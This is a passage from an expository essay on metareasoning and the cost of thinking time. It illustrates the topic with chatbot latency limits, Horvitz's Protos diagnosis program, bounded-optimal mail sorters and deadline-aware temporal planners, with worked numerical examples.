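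The user's wage is a reasonable estimate of the cost of waiting if they can do nothing else until the answer arrives. Someone who starts a task and goes to lunch loses much less. A 90-second wait costs $0.84 at one assumed price and $15 at the other. Neither figure is based on observations of what users would pay to avoid the wait.

### How the controller learns about the user

An operator can avoid setting a price by giving the controller a latency limit, such as an average of 20 seconds per answer. The designer sets this limit, and the controller needs only a clock and an estimate of how much further thinking will help. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, choosing the best system at a given price of waiting is equivalent to choosing the cheapest one that meets certain limits on average waiting time and errors. A limit on average waiting time therefore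 has a shadow price, as a shared token budget does, and this price rises when thinking becomes more useful, even if users mind waiting no more than before.

Operators can also misjudge how to meet a limit. Suppose a reasoning model takes 20 seconds on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so it averages 60 seconds. The operator adds a fast model that tries every question for 5 seconds and passes half of them to the reasoning model. If it passes on the hard half, the new average is 5 + 100/2 = 55 seconds, not the 5 + 60/2 = 35 seconds the operator might expect from the old average. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) calls this effect latency drag and reports it in tests on difficult mathematics questions.

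Another design lets users say how urgent their question is. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, OpenAI added such a choice after complaints about the router. Users can then account for things the question doesn't mention, such as a meeting in five minutes. But users, like developers choosing an effort level, can't see in advance whether thinking will help. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

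It may be better for the user to state only the urgency, for example by choosing "urgent" or "no hurry". The designer can write a table that converts this choice into a cost per second, and the controller can estimate the benefit of thinking, though that is still difficult. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the models did no better overall than choosing at random. Starting at a low level and retrying at the highest after a failure solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, but this requires a reliable way to check the answer.

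A controller could also try to infer how much a particular user minds waiting, perhaps from the time of day, the wording of the message and the user's past behaviour. The cost is modelled if the controller predicts how this user's loss will grow with each second of delay, which requires a model of the user as well as of the question. There would often be little data for such a model. An experiment would need roughly 16,000 conversations at each of two speeds to reliably detect a fall of 1.3 points in follow-up questions, so one person's history could reveal only a much stronger reaction.

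A controller may also model the wrong cost. The operator cares about follow-up questions and daily visits, while the user may care more about finishing a task and leaving. A controller trained to keep people active would learn the cost of delay to the operator. It could also fail to account for a user having a meeting in five minutes, which the user could have reported with one click.

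## A patient whose condition worsens during diagnosis

*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program that decides how long to work on a seriously ill patient's diagnosis before it recommends treatment. A correct diagnosis may be less useful even a minute later, because treatment that starts late does less good, whereas a chatbot's answer is usually just as useful to a waiting user after the same delay. How much the delay matters to the patient depends on the disease, which the program has yet to identify.

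### Whether to use a ventilator

*Reflection and action under scarce resources* illustrates the problem with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress, or she may be in respiratory failure. If she is in failure and nobody treats her immediately, she has a high risk of cardiac arrest. If doctors put her on a mechanical ventilator unnecessarily, weaning her off it may take a long time, and she could catch pneumonia during a long hospital stay.

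Horvitz gives the four possible outcomes these illustrative values:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| No ventilator | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If the probability of failure is p, using the ventilator is worth 0.40p + 0.70(1 − p) on average, and not using it is worth 0.05p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.46, so the woman should go on the ventilator if p is higher than that.

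Protos calculates p from a belief network, a graph of the probabilistic links between diseases, symptoms and measurements. The network for intensive care has 37 variables, and an exact calculation can take many minutes. Protos therefore uses an anytime algorithm called bounded conditioning. It splits the calculation into simpler subproblems, starts with those that should contribute most, and gives a lower and an upper bound on the final value of p after each one. In a typical case from the 1989 paper, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

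If both bounds are on the same side of the 0.46 threshold, the exact value of p no longer matters. Otherwise, Protos has to compare the benefit of narrowing the gap with the harm from the delay.

### The expected value of computation

The comparison uses Horvitz's two parts of the value of a computation: the object-level utility, u_o, which is the worth of the result itself, and the inference-related cost, u_i, which here is the harm from delay. The comprehensive value, u_c, takes both into account. The expected value of computation is the expected change in comprehensive value:

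EVC(r′) = Σ p(v′ | r′) u_c(v′, r′) − u_c(v, r)

Here v is the present result and r is the time or other resources used so far. If the program continues until it has used r′, it reaches each possible new result v′ with probability p(v′ | r′). The sum is the average comprehensive value of those results, and the last term is the value of stopping now.

If u_c is simply u_o minus u_i, the formula splits into a benefit and a cost:

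EVC(r′) = [Σ p(v′ | r′) u_o(v′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)]

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work through a medical example of this simpler kind, in which delay costs the patient a fixed amount c per second. The value of the result after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The best time to stop is when the next second would add exactly c, which gives

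t = −ln(c/k)/k

With k = 0.1 and a cost per second of c = 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds. The controller can set these times without information about which disease the patient has, as long as someone supplies c.

The ventilator decision doesn't split this way. Delay makes the ventilator less useful to a patient in respiratory failure, but Horvitz assumes that it does no harm to a patient who isn't in failure. Protos therefore includes the delay in the value of each action:

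EVC(t) = Σ p(q) max U(A, q, t) − max U(A, q₀, 0)

In this formula, q₀ is the current estimate of the probability of failure, and q is an estimate that Protos might have after t more seconds. U(A, q, t) is the expected utility of starting action A after t seconds, and "max" selects the better action. The formula has no separate term for the cost of time, but that cost equals the EVC calculated as if delay did no harm, minus the actual EVC.

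Suppose the bounds on p are 0.2 and 0.8. Protos uses the midpoint, 0.5, where the ventilator is worth 0.55 and is slightly better than the alternative. Solving the next subproblem will narrow the gap between the bounds from 0.6 to 0.4. Protos treats all positions of the new bounds as equally likely, so the new midpoint could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If it falls below the threshold, the recommendation will change. That possibility makes solving the subproblem worth about 0.006 if the delay does no harm. If the delay lowers the value of ventilating a patient in failure from 0.40 to 0.39, the EVC is still about +0.003, and Protos should continue. If the value falls to 0.38, the EVC is about −0.001, and Protos should recommend the ventilator at once.

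Protos repeats this calculation before each subproblem. This rule is myopic, but Horvitz also built a version that checks several subproblems ahead before it stops deliberating.

### Two diseases, two treatments

The time cost varies even more when a patient might have either of two worsening diseases. In one of Horvitz's test cases, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either hypovolemia, a dangerous loss of blood volume, or left-ventricular failure, a weakening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Doctors treat hypovolemia with extra fluid and left-ventricular failure with drugs that remove fluid, so the right treatment for one can kill a patient with the other.

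| | Hypovolemia | Left-ventricular failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give fluid | 1.00, falling by 0.01% per second | 0.05 |
| Remove fluid | 0.40 | 0.20, falling by 0.1% per second |

The right treatment loses value until it is worth no more than the wrong one, whose value stays the same throughout. At the start, removing fluid is the better choice only if the probability of left-ventricular failure is above 0.80. The values in the table imply these costs for a delay of one minute:

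| Probability of left-ventricular failure | Better treatment | Cost of a one-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Give fluid | 0.005 |
| 50% | Give fluid | 0.003 |
| 90% | Remove fluid | 0.010 |

A minute of delay loses three times as much value when the probability is 90% as when it is 50%. Protos could use a single rate of loss if every combination of disease and treatment lost value equally fast, but here the rate depends on both the probability Protos is calculating and the treatment it will recommend. Protos could calculate a new rate from each new estimate, but the next subproblem might change the estimate again.

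Delay can also change which treatment is better, as with the relief valve and the shutdown in the chemical plant. If the probability of left-ventricular failure is 85%, removing fluid is worth 0.23 at the start and giving fluid is worth 0.19. After ten minutes, removing fluid is worth 0.15 and giving fluid is worth 0.18.

### Where the curves come from

Using such values requires an estimate of how fast they fall. In 1987, Horvitz was working with specialists in intensive care and tissue pathology to find out how they valued a program's speed, accuracy and clarity. For life-threatening outcomes, he later used a method from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. A person imagines being in the emergency and being offered a treatment that would either undo it completely or kill them instantly and painlessly. If they would accept a risk of death of up to 60%, their present situation is worth 0.40.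 Repeating the question for later and later treatment gives a curve of how the value falls with delay.

Horvitz found that an intensive-care physician could estimate the loss from delay more directly in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second. In the example above, delay at first reduces the value of the right treatment by 100 micromorts per second for hypovolemia and 200 for left-ventricular failure. The percentage rate is ten times as high for left-ventricular failure, but the loss is only twice as large because the value of its treatment starts much lower.

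Each curve summarises many possible futures. For the woman with breathing trouble, the main danger of waiting is cardiac arrest. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* notes that the curve could come from a model of how this risk grows with delay.

A program called Puma adapted the curves to individual patients. It used formulas written by an emergency physician to calculate the cost of delay from a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Protos received the finished curves and a list of diseases and treatments.

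### When Protos stopped

In a ventilator problem, Protos computed for 20 seconds before making a recommendation. When Horvitz made the situation less urgent, Protos computed for 42 seconds. In another case, given the same evidence, it stopped after 112 seconds with one set of values and curves and after 232 seconds with another.

Horvitz measured the gain from stopping early by comparing Protos with a program that always finished its calculation. The table also shows the value of finishing the calculation and acting with no delay, as an infinitely fast computer could.

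| Possible diagnoses | Protos stopped after | Value with Protos | Value after complete calculation | Value with an infinitely fast computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypovolemia or left-ventricular failure, first case | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hypovolemia or left-ventricular failure, second case | 89 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Pneumonia or congestive heart failure, first set of curves | 25 seconds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
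| Pneumonia or congestive heart failure, second set of curves | Nearly complete | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first case, a complete calculation would have taken 865 seconds and led to the same treatment. Protos solved one of the 108 subproblems and lost almost no value. In the second case, it recommended giving fluid, while an infinitely fast computer would have recommended removing it. Stopping early was still better than finishing, because the treatments would have lost more of their value by the time the calculation ended. In the last case, the probability stayed close to the threshold until the calculation was nearly over, so Protos gained nothing by monitoring the loss from delay.

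Horvitz also considered a simpler program that computes until a bound crosses the threshold. It accounts for the falling values of the treatments, but it can't stop earlier when the remaining benefit of computing is too small. Protos did better by 0.01 in the second case above and by 0.04 in another case where it stopped after a single subproblem.

In the second case, when Horvitz doubled the rate at which treatment for left-ventricular failure lost value, Protos stopped after 113 seconds instead of 89. Horvitz attributes the later stop to a faster rise in the threshold, but it probably comes from the approximations in Protos and not from a real benefit of waiting. Giving fluid already looked better at 89 seconds, and a faster decline in the other treatment can only reduce the value of finding a reason to switch to it.

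These experiments are better evidence about the method than about medicine. The cases were simulated, and the same curves determined both when Protos stopped and how it scored, so the comparison could not reveal errors in the curves. Horvitz acknowledges that he exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay because the available belief networks were too small to need much computing time. In one case, where the value of treating pneumonia halved in less than 90 seconds, Protos scored 0.51 more than a program that finished its calculation, but such a large advantage depends on that unrealistically fast decline.

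### Acting by reflex

Sometimes even deciding whether to compute takes too long. Protos has to work out how much each subproblem will contribute given the patient's new symptoms before it can predict how fast the bounds will narrow. Horvitz therefore added a quicker check, which estimates the EVC from the average speed at which the bounds narrowed in earlier cases. If the estimate isn't positive, Protos immediately recommends the action that looks best given its current probabilities, or one a designer stored in advance.

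Suppose the preparation and the first subproblem together take ten seconds and would improve the decision by 0.010. If the patient loses 0.002 per second, the total loss is 0.020 and the reflex is better. If the patient loses 0.0005 per second, the total loss is 0.005 and Protos should compute. Using the reflex requires less information about the belief network's progress, but it still requires the rate at which the patient is getting worse.

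### How accurate the curves must be

One objection is that nobody knows these curves precisely. Doctors rarely know in detail how a patient would weigh a long hospital stay against a small risk of death, and in an emergency they have no time to ask. Horvitz replies that doctors already make a best guess about such preferences. Other researchers had stored several typical sets of preferences and picked one for each patient based on personality. Protos can likewise store typical curves, and it uses only simple shapes, such as a straight line or an exponential decline.

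In the example from Horvitz and Breese, the true cost of time is 0.04 per second, and stopping at the best time gives a net value of 0.233. A controller that assumes 0.05 stops too early and gets 0.223, and one that assumes 0.03 stops too late and gets 0.218. An error of 25% in either direction therefore matters little. But a controller that assumes 0.08, twice the true cost, gets only 0.111, less than half the best value.

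Protos showed a similar tolerance in a case where the patient had either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). When Horvitz made embolism treatment lose value 25% faster, Protos stopped at a different time but still recommended treatment for pneumonia. One case can't show that such errors are usually harmless, especially when the probability is close to the threshold.

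Another reply, suggested by Horvitz, is to analyse whole classes of problems in advance and give the controller simple rules based on a few observable features. A rule might allow 30 seconds of computing if a patient's blood pressure is normal and none if it is dangerously low. Such rules fit individual patients less well than a fresh calculation, but they take almost no time to apply. The controller would then need no curves, because the rules would already reflect the designer's predictions of how patients get worse.

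### More than the query, or a richer query

Protos has no such rules and must predict the loss from delay itself. It is given curves for this, but each curve gives the loss only for a particular disease and treatment, so Protos has to combine them with its own estimate of which disease the patient has. The time cost is therefore modelled, partly with the same medical model that produces the diagnosis.

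Whether this takes Protos beyond its query depends on the query. If a doctor asks only which disease best explains the symptoms, the belief network can answer without information about how fast the patient is getting worse. But if the doctor asks which treatment to give, the program may need the curves even if it doesn't try to control its own thinking time. In the embolism case with the faster decline, treating for pneumonia was best when Protos stopped, but treating for an embolism would have been best by the time a complete calculation finished. A program that left out the effect of delay could therefore recommend the wrong treatment. The patient's decline is part of the subject of a question about treatment, so a model of it adds detail to the query without covering anything beyond the patient.

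Even this richer query leaves out some of the information Protos needs. A list of symptoms and vital signs could describe a patient in the next room, or it could come from a textbook, in which case delay does no harm. Protos assumes that the patient is waiting for its recommendation and that the illness began when the symptoms appeared. If the woman had already been in respiratory failure for ten minutes, the curve should start ten minutes further along. If the only ventilator were five minutes away, Protos could compute for those five minutes without delaying her treatment. Medical knowledge can't supply these facts, but a nurse could in a few words, without Protos having to model the hospital.

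## A mail sorter and a traveller with a bus to catch

Every second of delay harms a seriously ill patient a little. With a deadline, delay does no harm until the deadline passes, and after that the decision is worthless. The controller therefore needs the time of the deadline in advance, or at least a way to detect when it arrives. In an automated mail sorter, the deadline is the arrival of the next letter, whatever the program is working on. For a traveller, the deadline depends on the plan. A route that uses the 10:00 bus expires at 10:00, while a route that uses a taxi may never expire.

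### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian use the mail sorter to illustrate bounded optimality. The machine scans the address on a letter, and its program must send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives, or the letters jam. Sending a letter to the right bin is worth 1, and sending it to a wrong bin is worth 0. The program can also reject a letter, which is worth a value between 0 and 1.

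A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the same environments. In symbols, it is the program *l* with the highest

V(*l*, M, E)

among all the programs that machine M can run. V is the average value of everything that happens when M runs *l* in the environments E. The formula has no separate time cost. A program that thinks for longer acts later, and V already reflects the consequences.

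Chess under tournament rules shows how bounded optimality differs from ordinary optimality. A personal computer could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time long before it finished. No program for that computer can always play the best move in time. But only a finite number of programs fit in its memory, so at least one of them must have the best average results. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists, even if nobody knows which one it is.

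The designer, who has to choose the program, needs to know how delay affects V. The program itself doesn't have to contain that information.

### Known deadlines, random deadlines and a fixed cost

Russell and Subramanian consider programs that run a list of procedures one after another, to make the search for the best program manageable. Each procedure has a known running time and a known quality, which is the average value of acting on its answer. When time runs out or the list ends, the program acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

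Suppose the sorter has a fast procedure that takes 1 second and reads 50% of addresses correctly, and a careful one that takes 6 seconds and reads 90%. If the next letter always arrives after a known time, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. That is the careful procedure when letters arrive 8 seconds apart, and the fast one when they arrive 5 seconds apart.

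The best program is also a single procedure if every second costs the same, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running. It is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. At 0.05 per second, the careful procedure is worth 0.60 and the fast one 0.45, but at 0.10 per second they are worth 0.30 and 0.40. Russell and Subramanian add that a constant cost per second is only an approximation for short times, because nobody can lose value at a constant rate forever.

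When the deadline is random, it can be worth running both procedures. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a letter without an answer scores 0. The careful procedure alone scores 0.36 on average, because the next letter often arrives before the procedure finishes. The fast one alone scores 0.45. Running the fast one and then the careful one scores 0.57, because the program usually has at least a rough answer by the time the next letter arrives.

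Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. They assumed that a network's accuracy rises with its running time, to 59% at one second and 99% at five. The best list of networks and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the list scored about 7% more without any extra computing power. It rejected fewer letters because a quick network ran first. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more around the same average. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

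To choose the list, the designer must know how likely the next letter is to arrive at each moment. Russell and Subramanian show that a system could learn good procedures and their quality from experience, but they leave learning the distribution of deadlines to future work.

### One program for every deadline

Their universal programs don't require that distribution. The designer picks a time ε shorter than any procedure takes to run, then finds the best program for a fixed deadline of ε, another for 2ε, another for 4ε, and so on. The universal program runs them in that order and keeps the best answer so far.

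With the two procedures above and an ε of half a second, the deadlines are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Neither procedure can finish in half a second. The fast one is best for the next three deadlines and the careful one for the last, so the universal program runs the fast procedure three times and then the careful one. It produces a fast answer after 1 second and a careful answer after 9, while the list designed for the random deadline produces them after 1 and 7 seconds. On the same machine, the universal program would score 0.49, compared with 0.57 for the list. On a machine four times as fast, it produces its answers after 0.25 and 2.25 seconds and scores about 0.80.

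A machine four times as fast is always enough in this simple setting. Suppose a specially designed program has an answer after *t* seconds on the original machine. The first deadline in the doubling series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the program for that deadline gives an answer at least as good. Running all the programs up to and including that one takes less than 4*t* seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore has an answer at least as good by time *t*, for every *t*.

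The general guarantee is weaker. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant *k* for which

worst-case value on a machine *k* times as fast ≥ worst-case value of any other program on the original machine

in all environments above a certain level of complexity. A universal program meets this condition for every time constraint in a given family. If its parts are only asymptotically bounded optimal themselves, and the largest constant any of them needs is *k*, the proof requires a machine 4*k* times as fast.

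"Near-optimal" here means that a constant increase in speed would be enough to close the gap in performance. On the original machine, the loss can still be large. If the next letter always arrived after exactly 8 seconds, the universal program would have only its fast answer, worth 0.50, while the careful procedure run on its own would score 0.90.

### When a universal program must stop

Universal programs are the strongest case for a controller without a model of its deadline. The proof for random deadlines assumes that the program receives a signal, called a herald, when the deadline arrives, and that it can act at once. For the mail sorter, the herald is the arrival of the next letter. If moving a letter into its bin took half a second, the signal would have to come half a second earlier.

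With a fixed cost per second, no signal arrives, and the universal program can't determine when to stop. Someone must supply an aspiration level, the quality at which the program should stop searching. Russell and Subramanian set it to the quality that a specially designed program would reach. Whoever calculates this level must know the cost of time, although the universal program doesn't need it. In the example, the level is 0.90 if a second costs 0.05, and 0.50 if a second costs 0.10.

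The proof also assumes that delay never changes which action is better, the same condition that Russell and Wefald needed for a separable time cost. The assumption excludes the chemical plant with the jamming valve and the patient whose two possible treatments lose value at different rates.

Russell and Subramanian leave out random deadlines that come without a herald, a signal that the deadline has arrived. They compare this case to "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is a researcher who could publish a paper now or improve it and risk a rival publishing first. If the paper is worth 0.50 now and 0.90 after six more months of work, but nothing if the rival publishes first, the researcher should keep working only if the risk of that happening in those six months is below 44%. A universal program would not help, because it would keep improving the paper while waiting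 for a signal that never comes.

The sorter's controller therefore needs no model of the outside world. The herald is supplied to it as a signal, and any knowledge of typical arrival times comes from the designer, who used it to choose the list of procedures. The researcher needs an estimate of the risk. A designer could set that estimate in advance if rivals appeared at a steady rate, but basing it on how far a particular rival has got requires a model of that rival.

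### The 10:00 bus

In situated temporal planning, a program searches for a plan as time passes, and the actions it chooses may have deadlines. An unfinished plan is of little use to a traveller, because half a route doesn't get anyone to the airport. *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning* (Coles, Shperberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a route with a bus ride. Once a partial plan includes the 10:00 bus, every plan built from it expires at 10:00. Time spent exploring the 9:47 bus may leave too little time to finish a plan for the 10:00 one.

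The real deadline may not be clear until the planner has filled in the last step. If the bus stop turns out to be ten minutes' walk away, the plan must be ready by 9:50. A connection further along the trip could also require an earlier bus.

Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, reduce this to a problem of sharing one processor among several partial plans. For each partial plan *i*, the controller has

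- M_i(t), the probability that the search will finish after at most *t* minutes of work on that plan
- P_i, the probability that the finished search produces a working plan
- D_i(t), the probability that the plan's deadline falls at or before clock time *t*.

The aim is to maximise the probability of completing at least one working plan before it expires. The model has no explicit time cost, but time has an opportunity cost because a minute spent on one partial plan lowers the chance of completing another.

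Suppose two partial plans each need five more minutes of computing and both expire in six minutes. If the planner divides the time evenly, both plans fail, but if it spends the first five minutes on either one, that plan succeeds. The planner can waste one minute and still complete a plan, but if it wastes any more, both fail. A constant cost per minute can't represent this difference. A myopic rule would also fail here, as it did for questions that need a minimum number of tokens.

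Sometimes the planner should begin with the less promising plan. *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two partial plans. The first has a 50% chance of being ready after two minutes of work and expires in two minutes. The second has a 75% chance of being ready after two minutes of work and expires in four minutes. Working on either plan for longer than two minutes doesn't improve its chance. If the planner starts with the second plan, the first expires in the meantime, so the overall chance of success is 75%. Starting with the first leaves enough time to try both and raises the chance to 87.5%.

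### Choosing which plan to work on

Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even if the controller knows every deadline. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Shperberg and colleagues prove it in the 2019 paper by showing how to turn any knapsack problem into a scheduling problem with known deadlines. Each item becomes a partial plan, with its weight as the computing time the plan needs and its value as the plan's chance of success. The bag's capacity becomes the time left before a shared deadline.

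The 2021 paper gives an exact method for known deadlines. The method goes through the plans in order of expiry and calculates the best amount of time for each. It is fairly quick when time is measured in whole units and the deadlines are not too far off, but too slow for a controller that must make this choice repeatedly during a search.

Shperberg and colleagues therefore proposed a greedy rule. It gives the next unit of time to the plan with the highest

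Q(i) = α/E[D_i] − log(1 − f_i(e_i))/e_i

Here E[D_i] is the average time until the plan expires, and f_i(t) is the chance of completing the plan in time if the processor works on nothing else for the next *t* minutes. The rule sets e_i to the length of time that gives the most progress per minute. It uses logarithms because the planner fails only if every plan fails. The probabilities of failure multiply, so their logarithms add.

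The first term favours plans that expire soon, and α sets its weight. In the example with the 50% and 75% plans, the second term is 0.35 for the first plan and 0.69 for the second. With α = 1, the totals are 0.85 and 0.94, so the rule wrongly starts with the second plan. With α = 2, the totals are 1.35 and 1.19, so it correctly starts with the first.

Shperberg and colleagues tested the rule on simulated problems with 2 to 100 partial plans. Some of the probabilities came from standard distributions and others from a real planner's searches. They ran each problem 500 times. The table shows the average share of runs that produced a plan in time.

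| Rule for sharing the processor | Deadlines known | Deadlines uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Schedule designed for diminishing returns | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Most promising plan first | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Equal turns | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Random choice | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Equal turns did no better than choosing at random. With 100 partial plans taken from the real planner and known deadlines, equal turns never succeeded and the greedy rule always did. The best policy could be computed only for some of the smallest problems. With two plans and uncertain deadlines, the best policy succeeded in 66% to 73% of runs, compared with 61% to 68% for the greedy rule. Surprisingly, the greedy rule did best with α = 0, which removes the urgency term, so expiry affects the choice only through the chance of finishing in time.

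An average deadline can be a poor guide to urgency. Suppose instead that the 75% plan has a 75% chance of expiring after two minutes and a 25% chance of expiring after ten. The average is still four minutes, so the first term doesn't change. But starting with this plan now gives a 75% chance of success, compared with only 59% for starting with the other.

The 2021 paper fixes this by comparing each plan's rate of progress now with its rate after a short delay. In the original example, a one-minute delay lowers the first plan's rate from 0.35 to zero and leaves the second plan's rate at 0.69. The first plan loses more from waiting, so it goes first. With the less certain deadline, the second plan loses about 0.59 and goes first. The controller now calculates a separate cost of delay for each plan from that plan's own distribution of deadlines.

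### From simulated problems to a planner

A working planner has to estimate these distributions during its search. Shperberg and colleagues added the new rule to an existing planner, which already dropped partial plans that were certainly too late but otherwise did not take time into account when choosing what to explore next. Over 20 runs on the same set of problems, the average number solved rose from 143.8 to 181.7 with the new rule.

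Nearly all of this gain came from one of the ten groups of problems, in which a single robot moves workpieces around a simulated factory. The planner solved 73.7 of these with the new rule and 37.7 without it. With the new rule, it did slightly worse in two other groups. The advantage depends on how tight the deadlines are. In a group of problems about pumping liquids through pipes, neither version solved any with half as much time. With twice as much time, the planner solved 10 problems with the new rule and 9 with the old one, and with four times as much the difference almost disappeared.

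### Bus or taxi

A planner designed only to have some plan ready in time will always choose a taxi plan that never expires, even if the traveller could almost certainly catch a much cheaper bus. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2020) therefore assigns a cost to each plan and to having no plan. The controller must now also decide when to stop searching, because a finished plan may expire while it looks for a better one.

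Suppose the planner has found a bus route that costs $3 and must start within six minutes, and a taxi is always available for $40. The planner can keep searching for six minutes before the traveller loses the bus. The only other option is a free lift, which would take ten minutes of searching to find. If the search has a 95% chance of success, the average cost of continuing is 0.05 × $40, or $2, so it is worth giving up the bus. If the chance is 90%, the average cost is $4, and the traveller should take the bus. Shperberg and colleagues prove that when only one search is still running, as here, the controller needs to consider stopping it only when a finished plan is about to expire.

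With several searches, the problem can be harder than the version without costs. If the plans' costs may depend on each other in any way, even finding the best first step is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard problems such as the knapsack problem. A new greedy rule still did well in simulations, with an average cost of 66.7, compared with 94.8 for the earlier rule and 202.0 for equal turns.

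Having a finished plan also changes which risks are worth taking. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the planner has time to explore only one of two partial plans. One will certainly lead to a plan that costs 15. The other has a 50% chance of leading to a plan that costs 5, and otherwise leads to no plan. If having no plan costs 100, the risky search costs 52.5 on average, so the safe one is better. But if the planner already has a plan that costs 20 and won't expire during the search, the risky search costs 12.5 on average and is the better choice.

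Coles and colleagues built a planner that takes this into account when it can't achieve every goal. They report six problems in which it differed from an earlier planner that simply kept searching for a better plan. The new planner left fewer goals unachieved in five and more in the sixth. These early results on selected problems show that the idea can work, but not how often it helps.

### Leaving before the plan is complete

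So far, the traveller has had to wait for a complete plan before setting out. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, remove this requirement. In their example, a traveller must reach an airport terminal in 30 minutes. The options are:

- **Train:** It leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the traveller will then need a ten-minute bus to the terminal and arrive too late. Planning the rest of this route takes 8 minutes.
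- **Taxi:** Calling it takes 2 minutes and the ride takes 20. Paying takes either 1 or 10 minutes, with equal probability, and the longer time makes the traveller late. Planning the rest of this route takes either 4 or 8 minutes, also with equal probability.

If the traveller needs a complete plan before leaving, they cannot catch the train, because it departs before the planning is finished. The taxi works only if planning takes 4 minutes and paying takes 1, which has a probability of 25%.

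If the traveller can leave earlier, the planner should work on the taxi route for 4 minutes. If that produces a plan that gets the traveller there on time, the traveller takes the taxi. Otherwise, the traveller boards the train and the planner finishes the route on the way. The chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80, or 85%.

Boarding the train changes the cost of further thinking. At the station, a traveller who thinks past the sixth minute misses the train. On board, planning can continue during the journey without delaying anything, as it does for the robot that plans while it crosses a corridor. But the traveller gains this time by giving up the option of a taxi.

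Elboher and colleagues tested several rules on sliding-tile puzzles with deadlines. When each move took longer, rules that waited for a complete solution succeeded less often, and rules that could start moving early did better. The most successful of these rules considered many possible starting times but took too long to run inside a planner. Simpler rules were slightly less successful but much faster.

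Real planners have less reliable estimates, especially early in a search, and some actions can't be undone. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) therefore designed their planner to start an action only if doing so raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set margin, and only after exploring some of the plans that begin with that action. With a margin of 0.10, for example, acting would have to raise the chance from 40% to more than 50%.

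Coles and colleagues tested this planner on the factory problems with one, two and three robots and varied the simulated speed of its computer. On slow computers, it solved many more problems than a planner that had to finish planning before acting. The advantage shrank as the computer got faster, and they note that waiting could become the better policy, because a planner that acts early may commit to a poor action. When they removed most of the requirement to explore first, the early-acting planner did worse than the other one at higher speeds. A few more seconds of search were therefore useful even when an action already looked promising, because they could reveal that it was a mistake.

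### Timetables and late buses

A route planner needs bus times to produce a valid route, even if it ignores its own thinking time. The planners that Shperberg and colleagues and Coles and colleagues built use the scheduled events listed in the problem description and the durations of actions to estimate the latest time each plan can start. They model the deadline, but they already have most of the model they need, much as Protos used its medical model to work out the cost of delay. To control its thinking, a planner also needs a clock and an estimate of how much search remains. It can estimate the remaining search from its progress so far, without more information about the outside world.

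As with Protos, the problem doesn't show whether anyone is waiting. Standard planners count time from when the plan starts, whereas these planners count it from when planning starts. If someone asks on Monday for a route for Tuesday, the planner can safely spend an hour on it. A user can tell the planner this by entering a departure date.

The duration of actions may be uncertain too. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must catch a bus leaving in 30 minutes and can take several routes to the station. The robot knows the deadline, but not how long it will take to plan its movements along each route or to carry them out. It can learn to predict both times from past attempts, which gives it a model of its own planning and travel. Without such data, it can use trial and error to learn a policy for choosing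 which route to work on, though it may then have learned only a good response to the time remaining.

Elboher and colleagues also assume that the world is predictable, so the bus always leaves on time. If buses run late, a live departure board can supply the new time. Without one, a controller must forecast the delay to use the extra minutes, which requires a model of traffic as well as a timetable. If the bus might fill up before it leaves, the traveller faces a random deadline that arrives without warning, like the researcher with a rival, and the planner must estimate how quickly other people are buying seats.

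## A robot and a game player whose surroundings change while they think

When a drone stops to plan in a gusty wind, the harm from the delay depends on where the wind carries it in the meantime. The drone can't look this up the way a route planner can check a timetable to see when a bus plan expires. One way to handle this is to treat thinking as an action that has consequences in the world, like any other.

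### Thinking as an action

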